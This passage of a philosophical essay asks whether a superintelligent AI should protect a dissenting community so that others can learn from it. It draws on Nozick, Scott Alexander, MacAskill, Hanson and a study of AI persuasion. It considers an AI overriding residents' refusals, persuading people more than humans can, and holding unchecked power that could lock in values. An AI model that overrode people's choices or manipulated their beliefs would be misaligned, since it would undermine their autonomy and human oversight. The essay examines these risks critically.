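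Paying people is one way to get trials without ordering them to take part. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick shows that a rule of paying people in full for every benefit their activities bring to others is incoherent, because receiving such payments is itself a benefit of living among other people, which they would have to pay for in turn. Economists ask only for a payment that more than covers the cost of the activity, so that people will do it. After the 90% simulation, the outsiders could pay each person in way B slightly more than 10 units for the year and expect to recover the money in about two months, but they would be foolish to offer this after the 99.99% simulation.

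The valley's residents would carry on without payment because they don't think they are losing anything. The AI thinks they are losing 10 units each, and the question is whose estimate should count. In *Positive Alignment*, a proposal for AI that helps people to flourish, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish "consented guidance", in which people authorize an AI to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for them. An AI that followed this distinction would leave the valley's adults alone because they had refused its guidance. It wouldn't need to work out the value of what their neighbours might learn, which matters only to an AI that is otherwise prepared to override the refusal.

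### Variety as insurance against the AI's mistakes

The figure of 190 years also depends on the AI knowing that its simulation is wrong only once in 10,000 times. If people checked the simulation's predictions against real results and never found a mistake, they would need about 300 checks to be 95% confident that it errs less than 1% of the time, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it errs less than once in 10,000. Nobody could collect 30,000 results from communities that had each run for fifty years. The AI might have other grounds for confidence, such as an understanding of why the simulation works, but that understanding could contain the same mistake as the simulation.

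A small doubt about the whole method greatly changes the answer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI judges lives in the wrong way, which would make its prediction about B worthless. The chance that B is better is then at least 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, however accurate the simulation is when the method is sound. The gain rises from 0.05 million units a year to about 5 million, which makes up for the trial's losses in two years instead of 190.

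This kind of doubt also gives the AI a reason to protect different communities. A community that insures against the AI's errors doesn't need to be new, and it stays useful for as long as those errors might go unnoticed, which could be a century or more. Nozick compares a variety of communities to genetic variety in a species, which is an advantage when conditions change greatly. If all one billion outsiders followed the AI's guidance into the same mistake, they would have nobody to copy in correcting it and might not realize that anything was wrong.

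Keeping a small community also insures against mistakes in the AI's guidance at a small loss. If that guidance were leaving each outsider 10 units a year worse off, one year of the mistake would lose them 10,000 million units in total. By the AI's own reckoning, keeping the valley loses 30,000 units a year. That would be worthwhile if the valley had a 3-in-a-million chance each year of saving the outsiders one year of such a mistake. Calculations like this should make people a little uneasy, since they can justify almost anything that affects few people and might help many, including ordering 3,000 reluctant people into the valley.

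The valley insures only against mistakes it doesn't share. If it gets its electricity and medicine from the AI, a breakdown in those systems will hurt the residents along with everyone else. An AI that is wrong about what matters may also be wrong about whether to keep protecting the valley. The insurance would be more reliable if the AI committed in advance to protecting the valley and people could enforce that commitment, though it is hard to see how they could if the AI was much more powerful than they were.

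### People the AI has not shaped

A mistake in the AI's guidance would be harder to notice if the people who followed it had come to think as the AI does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests how persuasive current systems are. In four experiments, an AI or a human tried to persuade people in Britain through text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They picked the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research, and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, it increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, relative to a control group who had a different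 conversation.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

Outsiders who say that the AI's way of life suits them may be repeating what they heard from the AI. If the 90% accurate simulation predicts that B is worse, and a survey of people who talk to the AI every day agrees, the survey may add no evidence. But if people who have never consulted the AI can also judge B with 90% accuracy, make mistakes unrelated to the simulation's, and find B better, their verdict exactly cancels the simulation's and the chance that B is better returns to 5%. A valley that has turned down the AI's guidance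 could provide this kind of independent evidence even if a thousand towns advised by the AI might not.

It is uncertain how much AI would shape people over many years. When the researchers asked 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. So a single conversation has only a small lasting effect, but nobody in the study talked to the AI every day for years. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, and an idealized-value AI might try hard not to. It would still be answering most people's questions, though, and in these experiments supplying a lot of information was what changed people's minds.

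Independence is also a matter of degree, and it is not the same as being right. The valley's residents have elders and preachers who may shape them more thoroughly than any AI shapes their neighbours. Their evidence is useful because their mistakes are likely to be different from their neighbours'. To preserve that difference, the AI could offer advice in the valley only when somebody asked, and only at the pace of human conversation. Residents would then face a very good debater, which they could probably cope with better than a system that makes about 37 factual claims in one short conversation.

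### Frameworks for many communities

Several writers have proposed a world of many different communities, mostly for reasons that go beyond the value of information. Nozick imagines a minimal state that protects people's rights and leaves them free to found, join and leave communities of any kind. These communities can restrict their members much more than the state does. A commune can forbid private property, for example, as long as it forces nobody to join or stay.

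Part of Nozick's case is that even if one kind of community were best for everyone, letting people try many kinds would be the best way to find out what it was like, according to the Fraser Institute's summary, *A Framework for Utopia* (2023). He thinks people and their relationships are too complicated for anyone to design the ideal society from a plan. A superintelligent AI might manage what he thought human planners could not. But he also rejects the assumption that one kind of society is best for everyone, and thinks his argument is stronger without it. He lists people as different as Buddha, Picasso and Elizabeth Taylor, and asks whether one kind of life is best for all of them. If he is right, the AI can't settle the matter by finding the one best way of life. It could still try to work out which life suits each person, so the valley's final protection in Nozick's scheme is its residents'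 rights, which still hold once the neighbours have learned enough from it.

Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a similar world with more institutions. A wizard reveals a new chain of islands, and groups of like-minded people settle them under their own charters. A united government stops the communities from attacking each other and from causing harms, such as pollution, that cross their borders. It also bans what Alexander calls memetic contamination, so a community that doesn't want television doesn't have to receive it. Each community decides how much contact it has with the others.

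That ban would help keep a community's evidence independent of an AI, but the scheme doesn't require communities to let others see their results. Alexander wants the islands mainly so that people can live among others who share their values and get away from those who oppress them, and learning would be a by-product. He doesn't think the scheme is practical without empty land and a wizard. An idealized-value AI could play the wizard's part rather well if it intervened as little as the wizard does.

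The philosopher William MacAskill comes closer to arguing from the value of information. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he worries about "value lock-in", in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time, perhaps because the people in power use advanced AI to preserve it. Since some of today's values are probably wrong, he wants humanity to keep its options open and encourage political experiments. A passage quoted in Matt Johnson's critical review in Quillette, *The Problems with Longtermism*, suggests charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws. Some could be Marxist, others environmentalist or anarchist, and people could observe which produced the best society.

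Johnson replies that history and the study of existing governments supply much of this evidence, and he asks how many times Marxism has to fail before people move on. MacAskill's example is Shenzhen, the Chinese city where average income grew about two-hundredfold in the forty years after the government loosened economic rules in 1979. Johnson points out that similar market reforms had similar effects in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. This is a fair objection to repeating old trials, but not to trying a way of life that nobody has lived, or an old one under conditions as new as those an idealized-value AI would create. Chinese officials may also have learned something from Shenzhen that they would not have accepted from Taiwan.

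MacAskill accepts that variety won't survive by itself, because stronger societies tend to absorb or crush weaker ones. He therefore wants international institutions that can limit this competition, and he admits that it is paradoxical to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson, who also supports more experiments, argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a central power strong enough to limit competition might itself lock in everyone's values. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than through competition.

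An AI that guards the valley is this kind of power. It must be able to stop the neighbours from invading, so it could also close the valley if it changes its mind. Hanson doubts that any single AI will come to dominate the world. If none does, communities may have to survive among rivals without a guardian. If one does, the power exists whether or not it protects anybody, and Hanson's objection becomes a reason to ask for protection that doesn't depend on the AI's latest calculation.

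Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, points out that MacAskill hopes for open-minded, morally exploratory values, but that tolerating deep moral disagreement also means tolerating closed-minded people who don't want to explore. The valley may well be full of such people. An AI that valued them as explorers would be protecting them for something they don't do and might find insulting.

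MacAskill has since proposed "saturationism", a theory on which variety counts for its own sake. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains that welfare still makes a future good under this theory, but each additional life adds less when many similar lives already exist. This avoids the conclusion that the best future consists of endless copies of the single happiest life. The valley would also have value even if nobody learned from it, and that value wouldn't run out after a year, as long as the lives there are good and few people elsewhere live like that. But the theory wouldn't necessarily protect the people who live there now. An AI might increase variety by designing a thousand new kinds of happy life and filling the world with them, and a few unhappy customs in one valley would add very little.

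The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains people who build AI, objects that saturationism treats variety as an end in itself. It argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways and arguing about the results, and no theorist can work out the answer beforehand. It cites Mill for this, along with Karl Popper's warning that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow.

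Popper's point is sound about knowledge that nobody has yet. It doesn't rule out a very capable AI foreseeing what less capable people will find out, just as a teacher can predict which theorem her pupils will discover next week. So the institute's argument works well against MacAskill, who admits that he fitted his theory to his own and his collaborators' moral intuitions. Against a superintelligence, it also needs the claim that some of this knowledge can't exist until people have tried living that way, and the dilemma about detailed simulations only partly supports that claim. Unlike saturationism, which protects variety but not people's choices, the institute's view does protect those choices, but only as long as the AI can't make the discoveries for them.

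### Residents as test subjects

Johnson objects to charter cities mainly on moral grounds. Real people live in cities, he says, and it is wrong to use them as laboratories for every social system somebody can imagine. He doubts that anyone would vote to be a subject in the anarchist city.

The objection is decisive against an AI that assigns people to way B. In medicine, doctors generally accept that a trial may assign patients to a treatment only while experts are unsure whether it is worse than the alternative. An AI that is 99.99% sure that B is worse would fail that test, however much outsiders stood to gain. The objection is much weaker when adults have chosen B knowing what the AI offers elsewhere, because they are living as they chose and their neighbours are only observing them. It becomes stronger again if the AI would normally step in to help them and holds back only because others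 can learn from their troubles.

The value of information gives the AI only a limited reason to leave children unprotected, and children haven't chosen how they live. Everyone already knows what happens to a child with untreated pneumonia, so the AI can't justify leaving her untreated on the grounds that the neighbours will learn from it. There may be a lot to learn about whether children do better in large shared households, but because the answer isn't known, nobody can yet say that growing up in them is harming the valley's children.

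The cases are difficult when the AI is sure that a practice harms children but the neighbours can't follow its reasoning. It seems wrong to let a child be harmed in order to convince adults, especially if the AI could earn their trust in another way, for instance with sealed forecasts about matters that hurt nobody. The AI would have to override some of the valley's current preferences to protect these children, so the zone would no longer be a pure test of the valley's rules. The neighbours would lose a little evidence about practices they would probably never have adopted.

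The ability to leave matters a great deal for adults, and for children as they grow up. *Rights of Exit* (2009) describes how churches, families and other groups restrict their members in ways that would be plainly unjust if a state did the same to its citizens, and how people who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". This answer is reasonable only if they really can leave. Alexander's united government gives free transport to anyone who asks and destroys any city that tries to stop them. Every child must also take a class, taught by an outsider, about the other communities and how to reach them.

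Alexander himself doubts that a right to leave achieves much. Americans can move to another state by renting a room there, but few do so for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and relatives where they are. To leave the valley, a resident would need somewhere to live, a way to earn money, schooling that counted outside, and assurance that nobody would punish her parents after she had gone. *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), a blog post about putting Nozick's idea into practice, adds that people need more communities to choose from, easier ways to enter and leave them, and some means of settling disputes between communities. It also mentions how hard it is to find out what is available. An AI could supply most of these things without changing any of the valley's rules.

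Being able to leave still doesn't replace having a say. The anarchist writer Kevin Carson argues that some places, such as workplaces and shared housing, can have only one policy at a time. If people there have no vote, they must submit to the owner or leave. A community where dissenters can speak and vote also produces better evidence, because outsiders can see what residents would change as well as how many left.

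Openness is harder to arrange, because the valley needs some distance from its neighbours to remain different from them. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, sorts possible futures by how well communities keep their cultures and how easily people and ideas cross their borders. One culture may spread everywhere if cultures are weak and borders are open, while strong cultures with closed borders trap people and let bad communities last as long as good ones. He hopes for strong cultures behind borders that are fairly open but protected against hostile takeover. He also describes a milder failure in which many cultures survive indefinitely and nobody learns from them. An AI that protected the valley for the sake of learning would fail in this way if it let the elders keep every visitor out.

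Outsiders could learn most of what they need from people who cross the border by choice, so the AI would not have to force the valley to admit observers. People who leave can describe its schools, quarrels and marriages, and people who move in can write home. If the residents want no cameras or researchers, the AI could respect that and still insist on free movement, a safe way to complain, and regular checks on the children's health and schooling. The neighbours would get a slower and patchier account than they would from a controlled study, but they would have less reason to feel that they were using 3,000 people as experimental subjects.
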